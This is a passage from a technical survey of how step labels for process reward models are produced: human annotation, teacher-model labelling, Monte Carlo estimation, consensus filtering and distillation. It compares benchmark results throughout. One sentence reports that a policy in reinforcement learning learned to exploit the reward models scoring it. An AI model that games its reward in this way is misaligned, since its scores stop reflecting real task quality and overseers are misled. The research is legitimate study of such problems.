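Anchoring could explain the shortfall, but so could chance or a difference between the two groups of people. At the benchmark's average length, 100 trajectories contain about 850 steps. With the correlation of 0.3 within a trajectory assumed earlier, the 95% interval is about 80% to 88%. I think the result shows that most labels would have been the same without the references, but the references could still have affected several steps in every hundred. Comparing both groups' labels with the models' labels on the same 100 trajectories would be more informative. If the people who never saw the models' labels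 matched them less often, that would be much more direct evidence of anchoring.

An experiment on search answers suggests that seeing a model's labels can strongly influence annotators. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), people judged whether a passage supported a sentence in a generated answer. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they edited GPT-4o's labels. Some of that increase may come from people labeling more accurately. When the researchers rechecked disagreements, an independent human judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first judge, and the researchers note that people make mistakes when they don't read passages carefully. Suggested labels can correct such mistakes and also introduce new ones, and the rise in agreement doesn't show how much each contributed. The influence may be weaker in *AgentProcessBench*,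 where annotators saw three sets of labels that often conflicted.

### Rating scales

Annotators are less likely to give identical scores when the scale has more points. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of annotators scored Korean-language answers from 1 to 5 after 30 minutes of training, using a rubric and a reference answer that deserved a 5. Paired annotators gave the same score only 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time.

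Some of this disagreement arises because individual annotators are inconsistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. They repeated their exact score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. The sample is small, but it suggests that we should not expect two people to give the same score much more than three quarters of the time on such a scale. Two annotators were within one point of each other in 78% to 84% of comparisons.

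In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) rated questions that a reviewer might ask about a scientific paper, doing the annotation themselves. They started with a graded scale, but a quarter of the way through, more than 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5, and they switched to yes-or-no labels. The middle grades add little information when people use a scale that way. Search steps may well be different, because many queries are middling and a yes-or-no label forces annotators to split them arbitrarily.

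Merging ratings raises raw agreement even if nobody's judgement improves. In *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026), people rated political texts on a five-point scale. On average, about half of the annotators chose a text's most common rating, and this rose to about 72% after the researchers merged the ratings into two groups. But five people choosing at random would average about 46% with five equally likely ratings and 69% with two. Most of the increase therefore comes from having fewer options, and a project that switches to binary labels needs a chance-corrected measure to show that agreement has improved.

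### Inherited errors and reference answers

Agreement also depends on how a rubric treats the steps after a mistake. Annotators in *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first significant error in a solution, and every later step automatically counted as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues left the later steps unlabelled.

Suppose two annotators read a ten-step solution, and one puts the first error at step 3 and the other at step 5. Under the AutoPRM rule, they disagree only on steps 3 and 4, so their raw agreement is 80%. Under the stopping rule, only the first three steps have labels from both annotators, who agree on two of them, or 67%. If the second annotator instead finds no error, agreement drops to 20% under the AutoPRM rule but stays at 67% under the stopping rule.

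*AgentProcessBench* has annotators carry an error forward until the agent recovers. This rule lets them reward a recovery, but they must also judge whether each later step depends on the mistake. The researchers introduced the rule to reduce ambiguity, but tested its value with models as scorers, not people. The models' step labels helped to choose the best of eight GAIA trajectories for each question. Without the rule, accuracy fell by 13.2 points with one scorer and 5.7 with another, and rose by 3.7 with a third. The published percentages all fit a test of 53 questions, so these changes amount to seven, three and two questions. The results slightly support using the rule to select answers, but don't show whether people agree more when they use it.

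Projects also differ in what they show annotators. Lightman and colleagues showed the correct final answer, because it could help annotators notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld the worked solution to avoid biasing them towards one method. *AutoPRM* showed the standard solution as well.

In search tasks, annotators who know the answer may judge steps with hindsight. An annotator who knows which Kevin McCarthy the question is about will see that the politician's biography is useless, but may also mark down a sensible query because it returned nothing. *AgentProcessBench*'s instructions to model scorers warn against this and tell them to judge each step by the information available at the time. Showing annotators the answer probably raises agreement, since both work from the same key, but some of the extra agreement may come from shared hindsight.

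### Disagreement about relevance

Labelling a search step usually involves deciding whether its results are relevant, and assessors have long disagreed about relevance. Parry and colleagues list overlaps between assessors of 0.30 to 0.49 in three older studies and only 0.15 in their own. Their queries lacked the longer descriptions that older test collections often included, so assessors had to guess more about what the searcher wanted. A person labelling a search agent's steps can read the original question and everything the agent has already found, which should help.

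Assessors also contradict themselves. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, compared the judgements TREC assessors gave to near-identical documents for the same topic. Among pairs with at least one document marked relevant, the two judgements conflicted 15% to 19% of the time. The rate over all pairs would be lower, because this count leaves out those marked not relevant both times. On two web collections with three grades of relevance, the rates were 19% and 24%. Most of these conflicts (82% and 72%) were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant". The TREC 2024 judges likewise disagreed with GPT-4o mainly about partial support.

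These inconsistencies are partly systematic. On one of the web collections, inconsistent pairs were on average 457 documents apart in the judging order, compared with 207 for consistent pairs, which suggests that assessors' standards drift over time. Scholer and colleagues also found that an assessor's earlier decisions about similar documents influenced later ones. Researchers who collect step labels can measure annotators' inconsistency by showing them some of the same steps again, days later and in a different order.

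Human labels contain errors. Suppose each annotator gives the wrong yes-or-no label on 10% of steps. A perfect scorer would match one annotator's labels only 90% of the time. Two annotators whose mistakes were independent would agree on 82% of steps (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they made the same mistakes, because of shared training or a shared reference, they would agree on every step and still be wrong on 10%.

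Parry and colleagues found a similar limit for search engines. They scored their own annotators as if they were search systems, using the original assessors' labels as the answer key. They put the practical ceiling at about 0.81 on a standard measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. The best systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. Parry and colleagues suggest that scores above the ceiling may come from fitting the original assessors' preferences. Likewise, if a student PRM matches one group's labels more often than a second group of careful people could, it may be fitting the first group's preferences.

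## Labels from a stronger model, compared with other labels

A teacher model gets the question, the steps and the rubric in one prompt, and a program extracts the labels from its reply. The quality of the labels depends on what the prompt asks for and how many times the teacher answers it.

### How a teacher labels steps

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, published the prompt they gave to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model. It contains a mathematics problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs, but not the correct answer. The teacher has to write an analysis of each paragraph in turn, recalculating where necessary, and decide whether the paragraph is logically and mathematically valid. If it finds an error, it has to explain the cause, suggest a correction, skip the remaining paragraphs and conclude "Incorrect". The last paragraph it analysed is then the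 first wrong step.

Labels improve when the model writes out its analysis first. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, label solutions with and without reasoning first. Its F1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first error, was 63.8 with reasoning and 47.5 without. But a correct label can come with a wrong explanation. When two annotators checked a trained version of the same model on 60 solutions, they found that it located the first error in 47 and explained it accurately in only 38.

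A language model samples its words partly at random, so a teacher may label the same step differently on a second run. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B label each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times and took the majority label for every step. For each solution, they then randomly chose one run that matched the majority on all steps, so that each training example kept a coherent analysis. A PRM trained on these labels reached an F1 of 67.5, compared with 63.9 for labels from a single run.

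Rahman and colleagues also labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves, without seeing the teacher's labels. The majority labels matched theirs on 89% of steps, and the single-run labels on 76%. Steps from one solution are not independent, so each figure could be off by about five points, but the gap between the two is too large to be due to chance.

Voting removes only the errors that a teacher makes on a minority of runs. Even so, it can partly make up for a weaker teacher. Sixteen runs of a model with 14 billion parameters gave an F1 of 65.1, higher than one run of the 32-billion-parameter teacher. (The student in *SRR-Judge* also learned from majority votes.)

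Researchers disagree about whether to show the teacher the reference answer. In *ScalePRM*, labels from a teacher that saw the answer gave an F1 of 66.4, about a point lower than labels from voting without it. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the answer distracting the teacher from the steps. It approves flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejects sound ones when the final answer is wrong, which resembles the hindsight problem in human annotators. However, the teacher that saw the answer seems to have labelled each solution only once, and its labels gave an F1 2.5 points higher than those from a single run without the answer. No variant combined voting with the reference answer.

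*AURORA* (2025), which combines labels from several prompts and models, reports that checking against reference answers substantially improved its PRM. In mathematics, then, a reference answer probably helps a teacher that labels once, but it may or may not help when several labels are combined by vote.

### Monte Carlo estimation

Monte Carlo estimation, the main automatic alternative, needs the reference answer but no judge. A policy continues the solution K times from a given step, and a program checks the final answers:

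soft label = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

One problem in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The correct answer is 40, because 10101 = 3 × 7 × 13 × 37. The solution divides by 3 and then by 7, which leaves 481. It then treats 481, which is 13 × 37, as prime and gives the answer 484.

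Suppose a strong policy continues eight times from the false claim about 481, and in two of those runs it rechecks the number and finds the factors. The soft label is 0.25, but the hard label is 1, which counts the false step as correct. If a weak policy continues eight times from the true first step, 10101 = 3 × 3367, and never factors 481, all eight runs fail, so the true step gets 0. The label measures this policy's chance of succeeding from this point, which depends on the policy's skill as well as on the step. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave the false claim about 481 a score of 88.9 out of 100.

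Sampling more continuations makes the hard label more reliable for true steps but less reliable for false ones. If a policy recovers from a false step one time in ten, at least one continuation will succeed 57% of the time with eight samples and 97% of the time with 32.

The same research team compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K, using seven policies with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The labels agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, and the largest policy did no better than the smallest. When a language model first discarded continuations that had succeeded by correcting the step, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%. This filtering helps with false steps labeled as true, but not with true steps labeled as false because the policy failed to reach the answer from them. To fix those labels, the researchers retrained the PRM several times and replaced labels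 that differed strongly from its scores. The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the filtering and 57.4 after the retraining.

Monte Carlo estimation also takes a lot of compute. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations, whereas a teacher can label the whole solution in one reply. For a search agent, each continuation would also need to run its own searches.

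### The Qwen team's comparison

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct separately on labels from people, a teacher model and Monte Carlo estimation. The teacher and the Monte Carlo program labelled the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K, which supplied about 264,000 training samples. The table gives F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench, which range from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (Omni-MATH), and the average accuracy of best-of-8 selection on seven other test sets.

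| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Teacher | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Human labels gave the best average F1 with less than a third of the data, but they were also for different solutions. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers for PRM800K, and a PRM may learn more per label from these than from ordinary solutions. Only the teacher and Monte Carlo labels were compared on the same solutions, and the teacher labels scored 6.4 points higher.

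Monte Carlo labels did best on GSM8K, where the problems are easy enough that a policy can usually finish them from a sound step, but did badly on harder problems. On OlympiadBench, the Monte Carlo PRM passed only 41.3% of flawless solutions and located the error in only 12.7% of flawed ones. It probably rejected so many flawless solutions because the policy had often failed to finish from sound steps, so the PRM learned to reject those steps. The teacher-trained PRM was too lenient, passing 97.1% of flawless solutions but locating only 24.7% of the errors. The human-trained PRM passed 87.3% and located 35.7%.

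### Why best-of-N favours a tolerant scorer

The best-of-8 column reverses the ranking, but its scores span only one point, and all three PRMs scored below the 66.2 achieved by taking the most common of the eight answers. The order within the column therefore means little. It is more surprising that the human-trained PRM was no better at choosing answers, despite its 16-point lead in finding errors.

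Zhang and colleagues blame the best-of-N test, which checks only the final answer of the chosen solution, even though policies often reach the right answer through flawed steps. They read a sample of solutions with correct answers and found flawed steps more often on harder problems. A PRM that correctly rejects one of these flawed solutions may choose another with a wrong answer, and so score lower on that problem than a PRM that accepts the flawed one.

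ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with right answers but wrong steps. Averaged over its four parts, the PRM trained on human labels located the error in 38.2% of these. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, an open dataset of Monte Carlo labels, located it in 3.8%, yet its best-of-8 score was only 0.6 points lower than that of the PRM trained on human labels.

Some PRMs also seem to score mainly the answer. Four published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In best-of-N, that low score can determine which solution is chosen, and the PRM then works much like an outcome reward model.

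Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, works less well with Monte Carlo labels than with human or teacher labels. A Monte Carlo score already estimates the chance of final success, so multiplying several of them counts the same risk repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels chose better when they used only the last step's score, while PRMs trained on human or teacher labels chose better with the product or minimum of all the scores.

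### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

The Qwen team then combined the two automatic methods in a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the teacher and the Monte Carlo labels agree on which step has the first error. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on that 40% did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the teacher's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

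The filter saves training time but not labelling time, since both methods must label every solution before it can compare their labels. The discarded solutions probably also include many of the hardest, because those are difficult for a policy to finish and for a teacher to judge.

Hard and soft Monte Carlo labels performed similarly on the unfiltered data, but hard labels did much better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference, and that soft labels interfere with a PRM's training by giving correct steps scores below 1. They also tried requiring more than one successful continuation to label a step correct, and results got worse as the required number rose.

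For their final PRMs, they filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3. The smaller model did better than its teacher, which scored 61.2 when prompted to find the errors itself. It also beat the PRM trained on human labels by 17 points, although it was trained on nearly six times as many samples.

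*DC-W2S* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning in biology. It collects yes-or-no labels for each step from several weak labellers, measures their agreement as 1 minus the variance of the labels, and counts steps above a threshold as reliable. With four labellers, a unanimous step scores 1 and an even split scores 0.75. It also checks whether the labellers judge similar steps consistently. Like any consensus filter, it lets through mistakes that all the labellers share.

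### Stronger teachers

Language models have become much better judges of mathematics since the Qwen comparison. Fan and colleagues published a ProcessBench table in September 2026 that includes recent models with nothing but a prompt:

| Scorer | Step or outcome labels used | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human | 56.5 |
| *AURORA*'s 7B PRM | Teacher | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and teacher | 78.3 |
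| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | None | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | None | 79.4 |
| Fan and colleagues' 4B PRM | 3,200 final-answer labels | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

The best prompted judges now find errors far more reliably than the PRM trained on PRM800K. People labeled the errors in ProcessBench, so this comparison avoids the circularity that Yang and colleagues warn about, in which one family of models supplies both the training labels and the final evaluation.

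In mathematics, teacher labels are probably no longer worse than human labels, at least those in PRM800K. The *ScalePRM* results also suggest this, since voted labels from a 32-billion-parameter teacher gave 67.5. But neither comparison isolates the effect of the labels, because the PRMs started from different models and learned from different solutions. A direct test would be to label the PRM800K solutions with a current teacher and train the same model separately on each set of labels.

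The strongest judge in the table, o1-mini, is also one of the oldest, and it was built to reason at length before answering. But long reasoning alone isn't enough to make a model a strong judge. Before training as a judge, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B scored 60.3, slightly below the ordinary version's 63.8.

### Training on final answers alone

Other researchers try to do without step labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is. Their PRM estimates, at each step, the probability that the solution contains an error so far. It then combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution, which training compares with the correctness of the final answer:

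prediction = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where each weight wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ ÷ α)

Here pₜ is the estimated error probability at step t, and a smaller α gives more weight to the largest estimates. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37, while the formula gives 0.52 with α = 1 and 0.87 with α = 0.2. Using only the maximum would follow the principle more exactly, but in early trials the PRM then learned to judge the last step and gave meaningless scores to the others.

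With the Math-Shepherd solutions, this method reached an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 to 38.1 for four methods based on Monte Carlo labels. On PRM800K it nearly matched training on the human step labels, but in that test Jia and colleagues derived each solution's label from those step labels. This gives cleaner labels than checking the answer, because a solution with a wrong step counts as wrong even if its answer is right. They acknowledge that their method still lags behind PRMs trained on human step labels.

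Fan and colleagues instead train a model to reason in writing about a solution, label every step and predict whether the final answer is correct. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. Checking the steps helps it predict the outcome, so training improves the checking too. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the F1 of the thinking version of Qwen3-4B from 60.3 to 85.2.

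They also derive a lower limit on how much the reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty left by wrong predictions − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known

The last term is small in mathematics, where the steps nearly determine the answer. It is larger for agents, which can make only sensible searches and still fail because they missed a necessary one. The gains on *AgentProcessBench* were therefore smaller. First-error accuracy for the same 4-billion-parameter model rose from 43.7% to 49.1% overall, but only from 60.4% to 61.2% on the HotpotQA search questions. A larger model's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 53.6% on HotpotQA but rose from 31.6% to 48.8% on GAIA.

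Better outcome predictions don't guarantee better step labels, even in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weaker model, accuracy in predicting outcomes kept improving while F1 for finding first errors peaked early and then fell.

### Training without any labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also does without the final answers. Its method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.43. The probabilities are 0.10 for step 1, 0.18 for step 2 and 0.29 for no error, so step 3 is the best guess.

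That calculation alone amounts to prompting the model for a label. The new part is to score about 13 solutions in sequence in one prompt, each with a proposed error position, so that the proposals for earlier solutions act as examples for judging later ones. Reinforcement learning trains a PRM built on the same model to propose positions that score well together. The method can favour useless patterns, such as marking every solution flawless, so the researchers penalise batches in which more than about three quarters of the solutions are marked flawless.

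They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the PRM800K solutions without their labels. F1 rose on every part of ProcessBench compared with the same model judging solutions one at a time:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised PRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The average rose from about 37 to 48, which is close to the 46.5 that the Qwen team got from 860,000 teacher labels, though with a model twice the size, and well below the 73.5 of their filtered PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues accept that their PRM may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors, but argue that it is just as useful in practice. In best-of-8 selection, it scored 60.1, compared with 60.0 for a PRM they trained the same way on the human labels and 60.0 to 60.8 for eight published PRMs.

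This is weak evidence, for the reasons the Qwen team gave. The filtered Qwen PRM scored 60.6 in the same test, and a Monte Carlo PRM with an F1 of only 26.6 on ProcessBench scored 60.0. The test barely separates those two, so it can't show that the unsupervised PRM judges steps as well as a supervised one.

The reinforcement learning results are stronger evidence for the method. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on the unsupervised PRM's scores averaged about 47% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43% for one rewarded only for correct answers. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy, training collapsed within 50 rounds using the human-labelled PRM but ran to the end using the unsupervised one. A general policy of the same size eventually learned to exploit both PRMs, but took longer with the unsupervised one, and Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained why.

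## Training a small scorer on a large model's labels

Once a teacher model has labelled enough steps, developers train a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the labels. This process is called distillation. The student can output just a number for each step, or it can write an analysis before giving a label. Writing the analysis takes far longer but often makes the student more accurate, though that depends a lot on the training.

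### A number or a written judgement

A language model normally ends in a layer that predicts the next token. Zhang and colleagues, on the Qwen team, replaced that layer with a scoring head, two small layers that output a single number. They read the number at the last token of each step, when the model has processed the question and the solution so far. Training then compares the score r with the label y:

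cross-entropy = −[y × log r + (1 − y) × log(1 − r)]

squared error = (r − y)²

They used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones. If the label is 1, a student score of 0.9 gives a cross-entropy of 0.11 and a squared error of 0.01, while a score of 0.01 gives 4.6 and 0.98. Squared error can't exceed 1, but cross-entropy keeps growing as the score approaches 0. When the student is right and the label is wrong, that one example can change the student's scores a lot.

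The other kind of student learns by imitating whole texts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, had QwQ-32B write an analysis of each solution, kept the analyses whose labels matched the known ones, and trained students to predict them token by token:

loss = average over all tokens of −log(probability the student gave that token)

The labels are a small part of this average. If a 300-token analysis covers six steps and each label is one token, the labels supply 2% of the terms. The remaining terms train the student to imitate the teacher's writing.

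A scoring head labels every step in a single pass. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it took 0.0005 seconds per solution, while a student that wrote about each step took 0.0306 seconds, about 60 times as long. At those speeds, scoring the 80,000 trajectories in the training run imagined earlier would take 40 seconds with the scoring head and 41 minutes with the student that writes, though search trajectories would probably take longer. The gap also depends on how much the student writes. On four GPUs in *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a scoring head scored 44 solutions per second, an ordinary model of about the same size that wrote its judgement scored 10.8, and one that reasoned at length scored 0.5.

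Writing an analysis takes the student extra time, but people can read the analysis, and developers can sample several and take a vote. A student that writes analyses may also need less data. When Lee and colleagues trained models on one academic subject at a time instead of all 14, scoring heads became much worse at choosing answers, while the performance of students that wrote analyses changed little.

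The student that wrote about each step did better than the scoring head in mathematics, but worse when the training data covered all 14 subjects. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a filter that kept a teacher's analysis only if it matched the known label on every step up to the first error. If each label matches 95% of the time, an analysis of four steps passes 81% of the time and one of 20 steps only 36%, so the student trains on few long solutions. The student gained least in the subjects where the filter had most changed the mix of solution lengths. A looser filter didn't help, but it barely changed that mix, so it was a poor test of the explanation. The problem could be serious for search agents, whose trajectories are often long.

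### Rewarding a judge for the right label

Imitation also limits a student to analyses that the teacher has already written. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their judge gets a mathematics problem, the reasoning so far and a new piece of reasoning. It writes its own analysis and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". The reward is 1 if that verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The labels came from Monte Carlo estimation, but a teacher's labels could replace them because the reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label.

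The best version, with 7 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for a classifier trained on the same labels without reinforcement learning. To find out where the gain came from, Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the method, using a slightly different labelling rule:

| Training | F1, 1.5B model | F1, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Label only, supervised | 24.1 | 35.7 |
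| Analysis and label, supervised | 23.1 | not reported |
| Label only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Analysis and label, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |
| The same, with unbalanced labels | not reported | 47.9 |

For the small model, nearly all the gain came from reinforcement learning, and learning to write analyses by imitation did not help. The larger model gained another 12.6 points from writing analyses, probably because it already reasoned better.

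The last row shows the effect of changing label frequencies. Half the labels in the balanced data were positive. Raising that share to 56.5% lowered performance by 12.6 points, because the judge increasingly tended to approve everything.

Training took about five days on eight GPUs, and labelling took another 14 days. Xiong and colleagues argue that step labels are worth this time because their judge scored far higher than an earlier one trained only on final answers, which reached 43.9. Fan and colleagues later reached an F1 of 85.2 without step labels, which weakens that argument, although they started from a newer model.

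### The SRR-Judge recipe

*SRR-Judge* applies distillation to search. Zhang and colleagues, a separate team at Huawei, ran four agents, ranging from Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V3.1, on each of 6,050 questions. The trajectories averaged 4.37 steps, for a total of roughly 106,000 steps.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is also the teacher, and it labels each step five times. Its prompt contains the question, the earlier steps with their search results, and the current step, but no reference answer. The rubric covers clarity, logic, the wording of the query and how much of the question the step addresses. The teacher returns a rating from 1 to 5, an explanation, and an improved version of the thought and query. The most common rating becomes the label, and the explanation and rewrite come from a randomly chosen run that gave that rating.

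The researchers then removed trajectories whose average rating conflicted with the correctness of the final answer, using a threshold of 0.7 for the correlation between the two.

The remaining ratings were badly unbalanced, with most steps rated 3 and only nine rated 1. The researchers sampled 10,000 items from ratings 3 to 5, included each step rated 2 three times, and created 10,000 examples of steps rated 1 by attaching an unrelated thought and query to a real search history. DeepSeek-V3.1 annotated these too. These examples are easy to reject because the query is obviously irrelevant, such as one about pottery in a search for a racing driver. The student's training data therefore contains many irrelevant queries but almost no on-topic queries that deserve a 1.

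Finally, they fine-tuned QwQ-32B for one pass through the data with the ordinary next-token loss. The reply gives the rating before the explanation, so only the reasoning the model does before it starts the reply can improve the rating.

When the student rates a step low, its rewritten thought and query replace the agent's. In one example, the agent has to identify an artist from clues that include a brief marriage to a poet and a school the artist founded in a village in the 1980s. The agent first searches for poets born between 1938 and 1941. The student rates this step 3 and writes that the agent should focus on the school, but its rewrite still looks for the poet, and the next eight steps fail to find the artist. At the tenth step, the student rates another query about poets 2 and replaces it with one about a pottery school, which finds the artist, Evelyne Porret.

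The question never mentions pottery, so the word may come from the agent's early guess about a pottery village or from the student's own knowledge. The rewrite added an idea that a rating could not have supplied. These rewrites raised a QwQ-32B agent's accuracy from 5.4% to 9.1% on BrowseComp, a set of very hard search questions, but the gain doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

### Comparing the student with its teacher

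The student's ratings correlated better with final correctness than those of its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1. The student's correlation was 0.479 for the average rating and 0.495 for the last step's rating. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the student evaluates steps more reliably than its teacher, and they credit their filter and the specialised training.

The filter makes this conclusion doubtful because it selected training data by nearly the same measure that the test used. Suppose that half the trajectories succeed, half get high average ratings, and the teacher's ratings initially have a correlation of 0.45 with outcomes. Ratings and outcomes then conflict in 27.5% of trajectories, and raising the correlation to 0.7 requires removing more than half of these conflicting trajectories. They include failures in which every search was sensible and successes that followed poor searches,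 the cases where a process reward should differ most from an outcome reward. A student trained on few of them may learn to predict success without getting better at judging searches.

The last-step correlation has another weakness. If the step contains a final answer, the scorer is prompted to judge whether that answer is correct. The rating is then partly a judgement of the outcome, so some correlation with the outcome is to be expected.

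The teacher also did slightly better when both models rated and rewrote the steps of a QwQ-32B agent:

| Benchmark | Agent alone | With the student | With the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 5.4% | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 23.4% | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 46.0% | 53.3% | 58.0% |

The differences between student and teacher are not much larger than the variation between runs, so they don't prove that the teacher is better, but they also don't support the claim that the student is. When the student corrected DeepSeek-V3.1's own searches, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, including a drop from 20.7% to 17.0% on BrowseComp. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge cannot yet supervise a much stronger agent.

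They did not compare any of the models with human step labels, which would be the most direct test. Training a second student on the unfiltered ratings would also show how much of the higher correlation came from the filter. So far, the results show that a 32-billion-parameter student can predict outcomes at least as well as a much larger teacher, which is useful when the teacher is too expensive to run.

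The Qwen team's student models were tested against human labels in mathematics. The student trained only on the teacher's labels did worse than the teacher, perhaps partly because it had to score steps without writing an analysis. The student that beat the teacher had trained on more data and on labels confirmed by Monte Carlo estimation, which gave it information the teacher didn't supply.

### Random and systematic errors

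A student can also be more accurate than its teacher, even with no other source of information, if the teacher's errors are random. Suppose a teacher mislabels a random 10% of steps. Among many similar good steps, 90% have the label "good". The wrong labels follow no pattern that the student could learn, so it minimises its loss by giving all these steps a score of 0.9. Similarly, it gives bad steps a score of 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.5, the student classifies every step correctly, although its teacher was right only 90% of the time.

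Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, give the general formula in an analysis of PRMs for problems with images:

expected label = (1 − 2η) × q + η

Here q is the true probability that the step is correct and η is the share of labels that noise has flipped. When η is 0.4, the average label is 0.6 for correct steps and 0.4 for incorrect ones. The student can still separate them, but it needs many more examples.

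Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose the teacher labels every query that copies the question word for word as good, even when the query is useless. The student learns this mistake from the labels, and more data only reinforces it. Taking five votes from the same teacher doesn't help either, because all five contain the same error.

A small model trained by a larger "teacher" model can learn the teacher's mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) gives direct evidence of this from particle physics, where small models learn to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. It compares students that learned from a teacher with identical students that did not. In all 30 pairs, the student with a teacher repeated more of that teacher's mistakes than the independent student did. Distillation also reduced some kinds of error,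 but where the independent student did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the taught student towards the teacher's mistakes.

Random errors can also do harm, because real students have limited data and can memorise individual labels. Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K and found that scoring heads were very sensitive to these errors, while students that wrote analyses were less affected. The filter may have helped those students, since a teacher will seldom write an analysis that supports a flipped label. Ding and colleagues trained for only one epoch because further passes led to rapid overfitting, especially on automatic labels.

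*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* retrains the student in rounds, replacing a label when the student's own score differs from it by more than 0.3 in the first round, 0.2 in the second and 0.1 in the third. In one example, a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10 scored 40.3 out of 100 with a PRM trained on the original labels and 89.1 with the retrained PRM. The method works when a wrong label stands out from the labels of similar steps. If the student has already learned the error, its score matches the wrong label, so the label isn't replaced.

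### Cleaning labels before training

Li and colleagues also calculate how flipped labels affect the size of training updates. For an ideal scorer, the average squared update from a step is proportional to:

(1 − 4η) × q(1 − q) + η

They interpret the first term as useful signal and the second as noise. For an uncertain step, with q at 0.5, flipping 10% of labels leaves 0.15 of signal and adds 0.10 of noise. Flipping 25% reduces the signal term to zero. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that every step has the same chance of a flipped label, but Monte Carlo errors are more common on some steps than others.

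Their practical conclusion is to prefer solutions that mix good and bad steps and whose good labels are reliable. They rank solutions by:

(p(1 − p) + 0.05) × R

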